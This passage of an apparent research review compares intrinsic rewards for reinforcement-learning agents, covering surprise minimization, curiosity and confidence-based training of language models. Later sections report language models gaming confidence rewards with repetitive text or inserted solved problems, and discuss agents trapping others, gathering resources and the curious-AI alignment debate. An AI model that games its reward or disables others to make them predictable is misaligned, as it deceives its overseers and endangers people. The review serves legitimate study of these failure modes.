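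Adding a reward for familiarity to a reward for surprise does not combine the two drives if both rewards measure the same quantity. An agent that receives 0.7 log p(s) for familiarity and −0.3 log p(s) for surprise receives 0.4 log p(s) in total, so it is an ordinary surprise minimizer with a smaller reward. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that such a sum always amounts to one drive or the other. The drives therefore have to act at different times or concern different quantities.

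### Two policies in one body

Fickinger and colleagues developed Adversarial Surprise, in which two policies take turns controlling the same agent. The Explore policy tries to leave the agent in a surprising situation, and the Control policy tries to restore calm. Each episode runs as follows:

1. The algorithm erases its model of the agent's observations.
2. Explore acts for a fixed number of steps.
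3. Control acts for a fixed number of steps. In the second half of its turn, it receives log p(o) at each step, where p is a distribution fitted to the episode's observations so far.
4. Explore receives the total of Control's rewards for that turn, with the sign reversed.
5. The turns alternate until the episode ends.

Control has the same reward as SMiRL, but it is calculated from observations instead of states. The first half of Control's turn doesn't count toward the reward, so Control can go through some surprise to reach a less surprising place.

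Explore's reward doesn't depend on anything the agent sees during Explore's own turn. Explore gets little reward for leaving the agent in front of a noisy television if Control can walk away. Explore has to find situations that Control can't easily recover from, and these become harder to find as Control improves.

### When the game covers the environment

In the four-room house, an agent that maximized the entropy of its observations spent most of its time at the television, because its objective rewarded noise as much as variety. Fickinger and colleagues prove that Adversarial Surprise avoids this problem if the agent can always reach a quiet state in time.

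A dark room is a state whose observations have the lowest possible noise. The proof assumes that from every state, Control can reach some dark room with certainty in exactly T steps, the length of its turn, and that the agent can also get back within T steps. Control then ends every turn in a dark room, because that minimizes the noise. All dark rooms are equally noisy, so the noise no longer depends on what Explore does. Explore can therefore increase the entropy only by varying which dark room Control ends up in, which it does by starting Control's turns in different parts of the environment.

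The theorem guarantees that every state is within T steps of one the agent visits, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the agent visits every state. If every room in a house is within T steps of the same quiet hallway, Control can return to the hallway every time, and visiting the hallway alone satisfies the theorem. The proof also assumes Explore can start Control's turn from any state, but a trained Explore policy has only a limited number of steps to reach that state.

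Without the assumption about dark rooms, the noisy-TV problem can return. For example, if Control has five steps and the television is six steps from the nearest quiet room, Explore can leave the agent at the television every time.

### The door and the switch

Fickinger and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds where some rooms were empty and others had lights that changed colour at random. In one test, the agent started in a noisy room connected to a dark room by a door, whose position changed every episode. Control acted for 32 steps, Explore for 32 and Control for another 32. The agent's behaviour went through three phases during training:

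- At first, it moved around at random.
- Control then learned to find the door and go to the dark room. Explore responded by going back to the noisy room and standing as far from the door as possible, so that Control couldn't escape in time.
- Finally, Control learned to lock the agent in the dark room during its first turn, which made it harder for Explore to get back to the lights.

Explore's response exploits the weakness in the theorem by putting the agent where no quiet state is close enough. It also gives Control a reason to make a lasting change. A surprise minimizer acting alone could walk into the dark room and stay there without touching the door. Locking the door changes the environment, but it only protects the agent from the noise, because the lights keep flashing on the other side.

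Another test included a switch that stopped the lights. RND and asymmetric self-play never learned to press it. In asymmetric self-play, one policy sets challenges by reaching states that a second policy must reproduce, and stopping the lights would make those challenges easier. SMiRL and Adversarial Surprise both learned to press the switch and did so about equally often.

The switch result therefore supports surprise minimization, but it doesn't show that adding an opponent helps. Adversarial Surprise pressed the switch more often than SMiRL only when the researchers erased its model of observations after each pair of turns instead of after each episode. They suggest that this removes the incentive to return to observations from earlier in the episode and strengthens the incentive to reduce entropy immediately. They counted presses rather than measuring how long the lights stayed off, which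 matters because Explore has a reason to turn them back on.

### Coverage and game scores

In a grid world with four rooms, Adversarial Surprise visited every room during training, and more rooms per episode than RND, SMiRL or asymmetric self-play. The lights distracted RND, while SMiRL stayed in empty rooms or turned to face a wall. In the Doom scenario TakeCover, Adversarial Surprise covered the whole width of the map within the first 1,000 training steps. RND missed both edges and SMiRL missed the right one. The results for Adversarial Surprise include Explore's turns as well as Control's.

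The agents also played four Atari games without training on the score. Adversarial Surprise scored highest in three of them, and SMiRL scored highest in Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agents learned to shoot enemies in Space Invaders, Berzerk and Assault, and to hide behind barriers.

In these comparisons, Fickinger and colleagues ran each method six times in each environment and used only the top three runs. This favours methods whose results vary widely, and Hugessen and colleagues warn that adversarial training tends to be unstable.

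### Switching halfway through the episode

Zhao and colleagues' Mixture of Surprises is simpler, using one network instead of two competing policies. The network receives a list of numbers that selects a skill. In the first half of each episode, the skill comes from one set and the network is rewarded for surprise. In the second half, the skill comes from a separate set and the network is penalized for surprise. The method measures surprise by how far each pair of successive states lies from its nearest neighbours among other recorded pairs.

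Zhao and colleagues tested Mixture of Surprises on 12 tasks for simulated robots. Each agent practised without a task for 2 million steps, then trained on the task for 100,000. Overall, Mixture of Surprises scored 6% higher than the same method with surprise seeking alone. Most of the gain came from a four-legged robot, whose walking score rose from 460 to 635. They also ran Adversarial Surprise on these tasks, and it beat the surprise-seeking method on only one of them.

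In two Doom scenarios with fireballs, Mixture of Surprises scored higher than a version that only avoided surprise, by 10% in one and 23% in the other. When the researchers added random noise to a walking robot's actions on 30% of steps, the surprise-seeking method's performance dropped, while the mixture's hardly changed. Training a single set of skills on both rewards, instead of a separate set for each, worked poorly.

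All these scores were measured after the agents had trained on a task, so they show that practising both drives prepares an agent for later tasks, but not that it learns to keep anything in order. The agent also switches between the drives at the halfway point, regardless of what is happening around it.

### Choosing a direction by its effect

The surprise-adaptive agent, S-Adapt, chooses between the two drives according to their results. Hugessen and colleagues first measure the average entropy of a random agent's states at the end of an episode. Before each training episode, S-Adapt picks a direction, either log p(s) or −log p(s), and keeps it for the whole episode. Afterwards, the choice receives the score

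f = | H(agent) − H(random) | / H(random)

Both entropies come from the distribution fitted to the episode's states.

For example, suppose random play ends at 25 nats, and a trained agent can lower this to 10 or raise it to 30. Minimizing surprise scores 15/25, or 0.6, and maximizing it scores 5/25, or 0.2, so S-Adapt should minimize. If random play ended at 14 nats instead, minimizing would score 0.29 and maximizing 1.14, so S-Adapt should maximize.

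The agent has to keep trying both directions, because it doesn't know these scores in advance. It uses a standard rule for such problems, which picks the direction with the highest value of

average score + √( log t / N )

Here t is the number of episodes so far and N is the number in which the agent chose that direction. The second term grows while the agent leaves a direction untried. If the scores stayed at 0.6 and 0.2, the agent would maximize surprise in about 12 of the first 100 episodes and about 50 of the first 10,000. In practice, the scores change as the agent learns. An untrained policy acts almost randomly whichever direction the agent chooses, so the early scores are weak evidence of which direction is better.

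### Where S-Adapt chose well

In **Maze**, where only the agent moves, S-Adapt settled on maximizing surprise. Only S-Adapt and the agent that always maximized surprise consistently found the exit. Even an agent rewarded for reaching the exit was less reliable, probably because it received no reward until it got there.

In **Tetris**, S-Adapt settled on minimizing and learned to survive to the 200-step limit.

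In the large version of Butterflies, a 32-by-32 grid, a random agent caught few of the butterflies. S-Adapt settled on minimizing surprise and caught more than half.

**MinAtar** is a set of five simplified Atari games that were not designed with entropy in mind. S-Adapt consistently chose whichever goal, raising or lowering entropy, changed entropy more. In Freeway and Breakout, it scored about as well as an agent trained on the game score. In Space Invaders, Seaquest and Asterix, the agent trained on the score ended with about the same entropy as a random agent, so a reward based on entropy gives little guidance on how to play them well.

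In the original Atari Freeway, which the agent sees as images, S-Adapt scored slightly higher than the maximizer but lower than the agent trained on the game score. The minimizer scored zero, whereas in the study by Fickinger and colleagues, a surprise minimizer beat the agents trained on every other intrinsic reward in Freeway. The two studies used different learning algorithms and processed the images differently, so the result doesn't depend only on whether an agent minimizes or maximizes surprise.

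### Where S-Adapt avoided the butterflies

In the small version of Butterflies, a 10 by 10 grid where seeking and avoiding surprise change entropy about equally, S-Adapt settled on maximizing surprise and so learned to avoid the butterflies. The random agent caught most of them, so S-Adapt left its environment more disordered than the random agent did. This result is an exception to Hugessen and colleagues' claim that S-Adapt matched or beat the agent trained on the task reward in all the environments designed for the purpose.

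The researchers then varied the number of butterflies on the large map. S-Adapt avoided the butterflies in the two most crowded versions and caught almost all of them in the emptiest one. In the two versions in between, it kept switching between seeking and avoiding surprise.

S-Adapt divides by the same H(random) for both minimizing and maximizing, so it compares only how far the entropy of random play is from the lowest and highest entropies it can reach. It minimizes entropy if random play is above the midpoint and maximizes it if random play is below. On a crowded map, an agent moving at random bumps into many butterflies and removes them, which already brings entropy close to the lowest level. Entropy can then rise more than it can fall, so S-Adapt maximizes it.

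### Is departure from random behaviour a measure of control?

Hugessen and colleagues argue that an agent whose entropy ends far from the random level must be exerting control, because a random agent can't respond to what it sees. But a non-random agent can also ignore what it sees. One that never moves in the maze, for example, still ends with less entropy than a random agent.

Butterflies is a similar case. Furutanpey and Dustdar simulated policies that ignored the butterflies' positions. The best of these walked to the centre of the grid and stayed there, and it caught slightly more butterflies than random movement did.

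The measure also may not reflect skill. In Space Invaders, an agent that plays well shoots enemies and dodges their fire, but the states it visits are about as varied as those of an agent pressing buttons at random.

A large departure therefore means only that the agent's experience is more or less varied than it would be by chance. The measure is useful for choosing a reward because it needs no task score, and it led to sensible choices in Maze, Tetris and the large version of Butterflies. A further problem with using it to measure environmental control is that preserving disorder scores as highly as removing it. It would help to compare the agent with the best policy that ignores its observations, as Furutanpey and Dustdar did for catches. It would also help to calculate the entropy of the surrounding objects separately from that of the agent's position, as Rhinehart and colleagues did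 for the particles and the box.

### One reward that changes direction by itself

In July 2026, Furutanpey and Dustdar proposed PRIME, a reward that is meant to lead an agent to seek surprise at first and avoid it later without any switching. They object that switching keeps changing the target the agent is learning to reach, even if the environment stays the same. The ideal form of their reward is

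U = information gain − λ × noise

The information gain is what the agent learns about the world's rules, and the noise is the entropy the next state would have even if the agent knew those rules. The two add up to the expected surprise, so U also equals expected surprise − (1 + λ) × noise.

The lamp with eight colours shows how this works. The table gives the reward in bits for one step, with λ = 0.5 as in the experiments.

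| Situation | Information gain | Noise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colours follow a fixed rule the agent doesn't know | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The colours follow a fixed rule the agent knows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent knows that the colours are random | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| The lamp is off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ideal agent with this reward would study the lamp and switch it off if the colours turned out to be random, but would have no reason to do so if they followed a rule. Turning away wouldn't increase its reward, which depends on the full state and not on what the agent sees. In theory, this reward gives the agent a lasting reason to stop noise without encouraging it to stay in a dark room before it has explored.

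The reward in the experiments is only an approximation:

r = novelty − λ log( 1 + max(0, noise − α × novelty ahead) / σ₀² )

The novelty term is based on visit counts and replaces information gain. The noise term estimates how much the next state varies. The constant α is 0.5, and σ₀² sets the amount of noise below which the penalty is negligible. The "novelty ahead" is the novelty the agent can expect over the next four steps. It cancels some or all of the penalty so that noise doesn't keep the agent away from unexplored places. The algorithm updates the reward only every 1,000 steps.

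Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME alongside SMiRL in the small versions of Butterflies and Maze, with the same settings in both environments. The table compares PRIME with two curious agents.

| Reward | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement between models | 1.72 | 1.00 |

PRIME did reasonably well in both environments with one fixed reward, whereas SMiRL failed in the maze and the disagreement agent caught fewer butterflies than an agent moving at random. But RND, which has no term for avoiding surprise, also did well in both. Results from these two environments therefore can't show that an agent needs both drives.

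The avoidance term in PRIME also contributed little. Near the end of training in Butterflies, the novelty bonus averaged 0.006. The average noise estimate was low enough to limit the average penalty to about 0.002, and expected novelty cancelled the penalty entirely in about 70% of training batches. Furutanpey and Dustdar themselves describe the agent as a novelty seeker in this environment. The designers chose to include the number of butterflies left in its visit counts but not their positions, so a catch makes familiar cells count as new again, while watching a butterfly fly around earns no bonus.

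The PRIME agents' success in the maze didn't last, and by the end of training they reached the exit in only 4% of episodes. Agents trained with the other intrinsic rewards showed the same decline. The theory predicts this, because an agent that knows a noiseless maze has no reason to prefer one place to another. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest saving a copy of the policy at its peak and training that copy on a task.

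The PRIME paper leaves a test with persistent noise to later work. In Butterflies, the noise disappears as the agent catches its source, so the experiment doesn't show whether PRIME would leave a noisy screen or switch it off. The paper also doesn't compare PRIME directly with S-Adapt or Mixture of Surprises.

### Seeking instability and holding it steady

Researchers can also combine exploration with control by rewarding control through a measure other than low surprise, such as empowerment. *From Curiosity to Competence* reports that agents rewarded for both empowerment and information gain balanced exploration and safety better than agents rewarded for either alone, at least when the agents stored their knowledge in a simple table.

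In *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) give an agent a high reward in states where small disturbances would grow quickly if it stopped reacting. For example, a broom standing on someone's palm falls over after the slightest push unless the person keeps correcting it, whereas a broom hanging from a hook settles down by itself. To keep earning the reward, the agent usually has to react well enough to stay in these unstable states.

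Shah and Tiomkin use Lyapunov exponents to measure how fast a small difference between two starting points grows or shrinks. The reward is the sum of the positive exponents, calculated as if the agent's actions did not respond to the difference. They prove that with the best possible feedback, the remaining growth is never larger than this sum. The proof doesn't cover every policy that a neural network might learn.

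Their agent chose its actions by simulating many possible futures, which takes a lot of computation. In October 2026, *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* turned the quantity into a reward for each step, called F-CIP, that standard reinforcement learning can use. For a system described by a single number, the reward is

r = log( S + f² )

Here f is the factor by which a small difference grows in one step, and S summarizes earlier steps. S starts at 1, and after each step it becomes S / (S + f²). If differences grow by 20% per step, f is 1.2, S shrinks toward zero and the reward approaches log 1.44, about 0.36 nats. If differences shrink by 10% per step, f is 0.9, S approaches 0.19 and the reward approaches log 1, which is zero. For a robot, f and S become matrices, and the policy receives S as an extra input.

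The first tests used three simulated pendulum systems and a "gibbon", a flat humanoid figure. The table gives the height of the tip or head near the end of an episode, averaged over ten runs, on a scale from 0 (hanging down) to 1 (fully upright).

| System | F-CIP | ICM | Reward for varied states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Double pendulum | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Triple pendulum | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
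| Gibbon | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The pendulums started every episode hanging down, so these agents had to swing up and balance without any task reward. The gibbon started half of its training episodes near upright. Measuring height favours F-CIP because it rewards being in the unstable upright position, while a curious agent has no reason to stay upright once it can predict what happens there.

F-CIP also helped agents learn to move. A two-legged robot first practised on F-CIP alone, then trained on F-CIP plus a reward for forward speed. It learned to run upright and scored 0.60 on a hand-designed measure of walking. A robot trained only on speed scooted along the ground and scored 0.10, while one trained directly on the hand-designed measure scored 0.78. Robots that had practised on other intrinsic rewards also scooted, but their later training rewarded only speed, whereas the F-CIP robot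 kept its intrinsic reward.

This reward has its own version of the noisy-TV problem. An agent can earn a high reward by spinning its joints or thrashing, because small differences also grow quickly in wild motion. The researchers prevented this by adding friction to the simulated joints, without changing the reward. The method also needs exact information from the simulator about how differences grow, which a physical robot doesn't have.

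F-CIP gives an agent a reason to move in a quiet environment, where a surprise minimizer would stay still. Whether it helps in a disturbed environment is unknown, because the tests included no moving objects or persistent outside disturbances. Static that doesn't depend on the current state would add nothing to the reward, since it doesn't make small differences grow. But a chaotic machine that the agent could start but not control would increase the reward, so the agent could have a reason to turn it on.

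## What the rewards might do in more capable systems

Experiments so far have used agents in small games and simulations. Nobody seems to have trained a far more capable agent on one of these rewards alone and measured what it did to its surroundings. The closest measurements come from language models and concern accuracy rather than control. Predictions about more capable agents rest on arguments or on proofs about idealized agents.

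### Rewarding a language model for confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one according to those probabilities. To train a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, developers usually have it write several answers to each question and compare them with the known solution. Training then makes the model more likely to write the better answers.

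Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, left out the known solutions and rewarded the model for its own confidence. Their method, RENT, pays for low entropy:

r = −(1/T) Σ H(p_t)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and H(p_t) is the entropy of the probability distribution from which the model drew token t. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.24 bits.

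After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on five sets of mathematics and science questions rose from 50.2% to 57.7%, and its score on 30 problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition, rose from 11% to 27%. Part of the gain was unrelated to confidence. Random rewards raised the same model's average to 52.8%, and so did a reward for putting answers in the right format.

For four of the five sets, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained their models on the test questions, without using the answers. For the fifth, a set of grade-school problems called GSM8K, they used separate test questions. Five of their six models gained between 0.2 and 1.1 points on GSM8K, and the sixth gained 11.

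*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes Intuitor, a method that uses a similar reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the token probabilities are from being equal. The table shows the percentage of questions a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got right before and after training on 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) |
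|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Intuitor | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor came close to the usual method in mathematics and beat it in programming, which neither method had trained its model to do. Zhao, Kang and colleagues suggest this is because Intuitor rewards the whole chain of reasoning, not just the final answer.

### How the gains disappear

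These improvements often don't last. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on self-certainty in *No Free Lunch* (2025). The model's score on MATH500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% after 20 training steps, then fell to 45.4% after 80. They attribute most of the early gain to better instruction following, and models that already followed instructions well gained little.

Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind, became rarer as training went on. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) reports the same pattern. Of the five training methods it compares, the two versions of Intuitor produced the most confident models, which also used the fewest of these words. It also warns that using more of these words doesn't always mean better reasoning.

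He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the rise and fall mathematically. Suppose the reward goes to whichever answer the model gives most often, and that answer has probability p. The best policy for one round of training gives it the probability

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β sets the penalty for changing the model. If β is 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds. Real training moves in the same direction, but only part of the way each round. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so training helps if the model's most likely answers are mostly correct and reinforces its mistakes if they aren't.

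He and colleagues checked this by using a confidence reward to train a model separately on each of 25 problems. On 22 of them, training only made the model's most likely answer more likely. On the other three, it changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse.

They then compared five intrinsic rewards on a large set of problems. All five eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since each extra token can only lower that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led the model to fill its answers with repetitive text it could predict almost perfectly, which resembles the dark-room problem.

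Zhao, Kang and colleagues saw a cleverer version of this failure when they used a fixed copy of the original model to score answers. After about 100 steps, the model in training learned to add a problem it had already solved to its answers, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. They prevented this by having the current model score its own answers.

Collapse is not inevitable. He and colleagues avoided it by training on small sets of problems, and in *No Free Lunch* a model specialized in mathematics kept improving throughout. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), success requires that the model already assign useful probability to good solutions and tend to be more confident when it is right.

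### A third way to reduce uncertainty

The surprise minimizers in the earlier experiments reduced their uncertainty by controlling a disturbance or by hiding from it. A language model can also reduce its uncertainty by becoming confident, without changing the world or what it observes.

The lamp with eight random colours shows how rewarding confidence differs from rewarding low surprise. An accurate forecast gives each colour a probability of 1/8 and has an entropy of 3 bits. If the agent always gives blue a probability of 99% and divides the rest equally among the other colours, the entropy of its forecast falls to 0.11 bits, but its average surprise at the colours that actually appear rises from 3 bits to 8.3. A reward for confidence would favour this forecast, while SMiRL would penalize it because SMiRL's reward compares the model with what happened.

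When a language model generates text, its forecasts are not even compared with events. The model draws its tokens from its own forecasts, so greater confidence lowers the surprise of the text it writes, whether or not the text is true. In the IC2 experiments, the policy could not earn reward this way because it could not adjust the model that supplied its beliefs.

Mathematics problems also give a model almost nothing to control. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Count Counts* that these tasks have no random outside world and that the next state is always the text so far plus the new token. The model therefore has no disturbance to stop or avoid, so the collapse of these models is weak evidence about whether a surprise minimizer would steady a building or a street. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that when training can adjust the probabilities behind the reward, it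 may do that instead of improving anything else.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Other researchers reward language models for the unfamiliar. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, keep the usual reward for correct answers and add a bonus for text that the model itself finds improbable:

B = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t)

CDE's bonus is exactly one of the confidence rewards in *No Free Lunch* with its sign reversed, yet both have improved mathematics scores for at least part of training. Unlike the confidence reward, CDE also checks whether the answers are correct. Its bonus favours unusual answers among the correct ones, and among the wrong ones it leaves confident answers with the largest penalty. Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a fraction of the main reward so that the model can't gain by producing improbable nonsense.

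The bonus raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on four mathematics tests from 48.2% to 50.6%. Keeping the bonus at full strength throughout training left the average at 48.2%. This fits the pattern in games, where a permanent curiosity reward can pull an agent away from its task.

*Count Counts* uses a novelty reward instead. Each time a piece of text comes up, the algorithm gives it a fresh set of random labels, each +1 or −1, and a network learns to predict them. The network's best prediction is the average of the labels so far. After n visits, the square of that average is typically 1/n, so the network's output can serve as a visit count. With this bonus, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 40.5% to 42.2% under one training algorithm and from 42.2% to 44.9% under another. A model could collect bonuses by producing repetition, needless code or rare characters, a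 version of the noisy-television problem in which the agent generates the noise itself, so the researchers filter out bonuses for these.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that bonuses like CDE's aren't curiosity at all, because they measure the variety of the model's output and not how well it predicts the world. Schmidhuber, who designed the first curious agents, is one of the paper's coauthors. They propose that a curious agent must

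- predict how its environment will respond to its actions,
- improve those predictions from what it observes as it goes,
- choose actions for the improvement it expects, and
- keep what it has learned after the observations drop out of the limited text it can take in.

They add that an agent doing open-ended research must choose its own questions. In their example, an agent studying a new material is curious if it runs the experiment that best separates its hypotheses and uses the result to make its next choice. If it thinks up varied hypotheses but tests them in arbitrary order, it is only sampling.

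One objection is that language models already improve their predictions as they read, without changes to their weights. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but not the third or fourth. They suggest testing the third by offering an agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task, then checking whether it prefers the more informative one and whether that preference disappears when researchers remove the curiosity signal. The paper contains no experiments.

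Few current language-model agents are curious by this definition, so we can learn little from their behaviour about what curiosity would do at scale. The definition also doesn't cover control. An agent could meet every condition by running experiments, whether or not it cleaned up after each one.

### Trapping others to make them predictable

Rhinehart and colleagues, who built IC2, give the most specific warning about surprise minimization. They expect that if several robots with niche-creation or similar rewards shared an environment, they would probably learn to trap or disable one another, because a disabled robot is no longer a source of uncertainty. Without safeguards, such an agent might also trap or destroy living things, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would reduce its future uncertainty more.

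Their own experiments support one premise of this argument, since agents with these rewards learned to freeze, pin or shoot moving objects without being told to. Whether the behaviour extends to people is untested. The particles and the box couldn't resist, and no agent had the option of cooperating with anything. The warning also depends on disabling others being easier than avoiding them, but several surprise minimizers hid instead.

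The exception for cooperation may be narrower than it sounds. Niche creation and IC2 penalize even predictable change, so a person who kept to a published timetable would still lower the agent's reward, like the goat on its known circuit. An agent with either reward would have more reason to cooperate with people who keep other things steady, such as the technician who maintains its power supply. A designer could leave people out of the agent's model, but then the reward wouldn't reflect whether the agent had hurt them.

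### Agents that want only knowledge

A knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, aims only to explore its world completely. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed an ideal version that needs no teacher to supply rewards. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter later extended the idea to worlds with randomness, designing an agent that seeks information gain and ignores noise.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter also prove that this agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent stuck at the bottom of a pit has little left to learn, so it has a reason to stay out even though nothing rewards it for surviving. They show that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, so it can still learn about the pit from outside. For example, it might drop a stone to find out how deep the pit is.

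This kind of caution requires the agent to suspect a trap before falling in. The ideal agent starts with a set of possible worlds that includes the true one, and updates its beliefs exactly. Trained agents have learned about danger in a cruder way. The first curious Mario agent fell into the same pit over and over, and the explorers of Montezuma's Revenge kept jumping over skulls. Neither behavior did lasting harm, because the game restarted, so the experiments don't show whether a trained curious agent would be careful if it had only one life.

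### Exploration that destroys the explorer

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment from a very broad class, it eventually does about as well as the best possible policy. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that such an agent has to keep trying everything.

An agent can never be sure an option will stay bad. Suppose it gives up on a button after 1,000 useless presses. Some possible environment looks identical up to that point but gives the highest reward from the next press onwards, and the agent would do badly there forever. To be optimal in both environments, it has to press the button again from time to time.

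It follows that every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. One such event is the agent's own destruction. If an experiment has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, 100 attempts carry a 63% risk and 500 attempts a 99% risk. The agent avoids eventual destruction only if it loses the ability to run the experiment, which is the incapacity in the paper's title. Cohen, Catt and Hutter don't consider a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself, however. The theorem doesn't cover environments in which the agent could count on nearly the highest reward forever, because it could then safely stop exploring.

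Curiosity is one way to achieve this kind of optimality. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), introduces Inq, an agent that pursues a reward but stops to explore more often when it expects to learn more. Inq is optimal in this sense in every computable environment, provided it looks only a limited distance ahead, so the result about destruction applies to it.

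The danger comes from demanding success in every possible environment, not from wanting information. A knowledge-seeking agent that believes an action is a trap can avoid it forever, though it will sometimes be wrong. No experiment on intrinsic rewards has tested whether the theorem matters in practice, because the environments restart after each death and engineers don't need robots that are optimal in all computable worlds. The theorem does show that an agent can't both be guaranteed to succeed in every possible environment and be safe in a world with fatal mistakes it doesn't know about in advance.

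### Whether a curious agent would collect resources

Many goals are easier to reach with more energy, equipment and time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. It seems to apply to the goal of gathering information, since a better telescope shows more stars and a switched-off agent learns nothing.

The incentive is stronger when there is more to learn and the agent has more time. Suppose an agent learns 1 bit per step, and could spend 20 steps building an instrument that doubles this rate. Over 100 steps, it would learn 160 bits if it built the instrument and 100 if it didn't. Over 30 steps, it would learn 20 bits with the instrument and 30 without. If the world contained only 60 bits to learn, an agent with 100 steps would learn them all either way, so the instrument wouldn't increase the total it learned. An agent curious about one machine may therefore want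 very little, while one curious about the whole universe could always learn more by building more instruments.

Gaining information and keeping options open can also conflict, as they did for the empowerment agent in Viteri and colleagues' alarm environment. An agent that seeks options for their own sake should keep them even when giving them up would teach it something, while one that seeks information should keep only the options it expects to learn from.

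The closest experimental evidence is from Montezuma's Revenge, where curious agents collected keys but didn't save them for later doors. The argument about resources depends on the sort of planning that saving keys requires. A more capable agent might well save them, though none of these experiments shows this.

### The case for a "maximally curious" AI

When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he proposed building a maximally curious AI that tries to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would be on humanity's side because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

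The blogger Scott Alexander objected that month, in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan*, that developers don't know how to give an AI exactly the goal they intend. He added that the plan would be bad even if it worked, since many scientists are curious about fruit flies and the flies usually come to harm as a result.

The language-model results give some support to Alexander's first objection. RENT and Intuitor were designed to improve reasoning by rewarding confidence, but models trained for long enough on such rewards became confident without reasoning better. The second objection depends on what "interesting" means, which differs among the four kinds of curiosity reward.

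An agent rewarded for information gain about the world's rules would be interested in people until it understood how they behave. After that, it would have no reason to protect them, and it might even have a reason to let them come to harm if it needed their land, for example to build a telescope. Rewards for learning progress and novelty fade in a similar way. A reward for prediction error doesn't fade, because nobody is entirely predictable, but a screen of random static is even less predictable and takes far fewer resources to maintain.

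Musk's argument is strongest for an agent rewarded for information about the world's present state, because people keep moving and changing their minds. In Doom, the agent with this reward watched the monsters and shot almost none, which is evidence that a curious agent can have a reason to leave moving things alive. But this isn't true of curious agents in general. In Mario, an agent rewarded for prediction error learned to kill enemies that blocked its way to new scenes.

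Even the watching agent's reward did not depend on how its monsters fared. The same reward would be as high for a panicking crowd as for a contented one, and probably higher, since panic is harder to predict.
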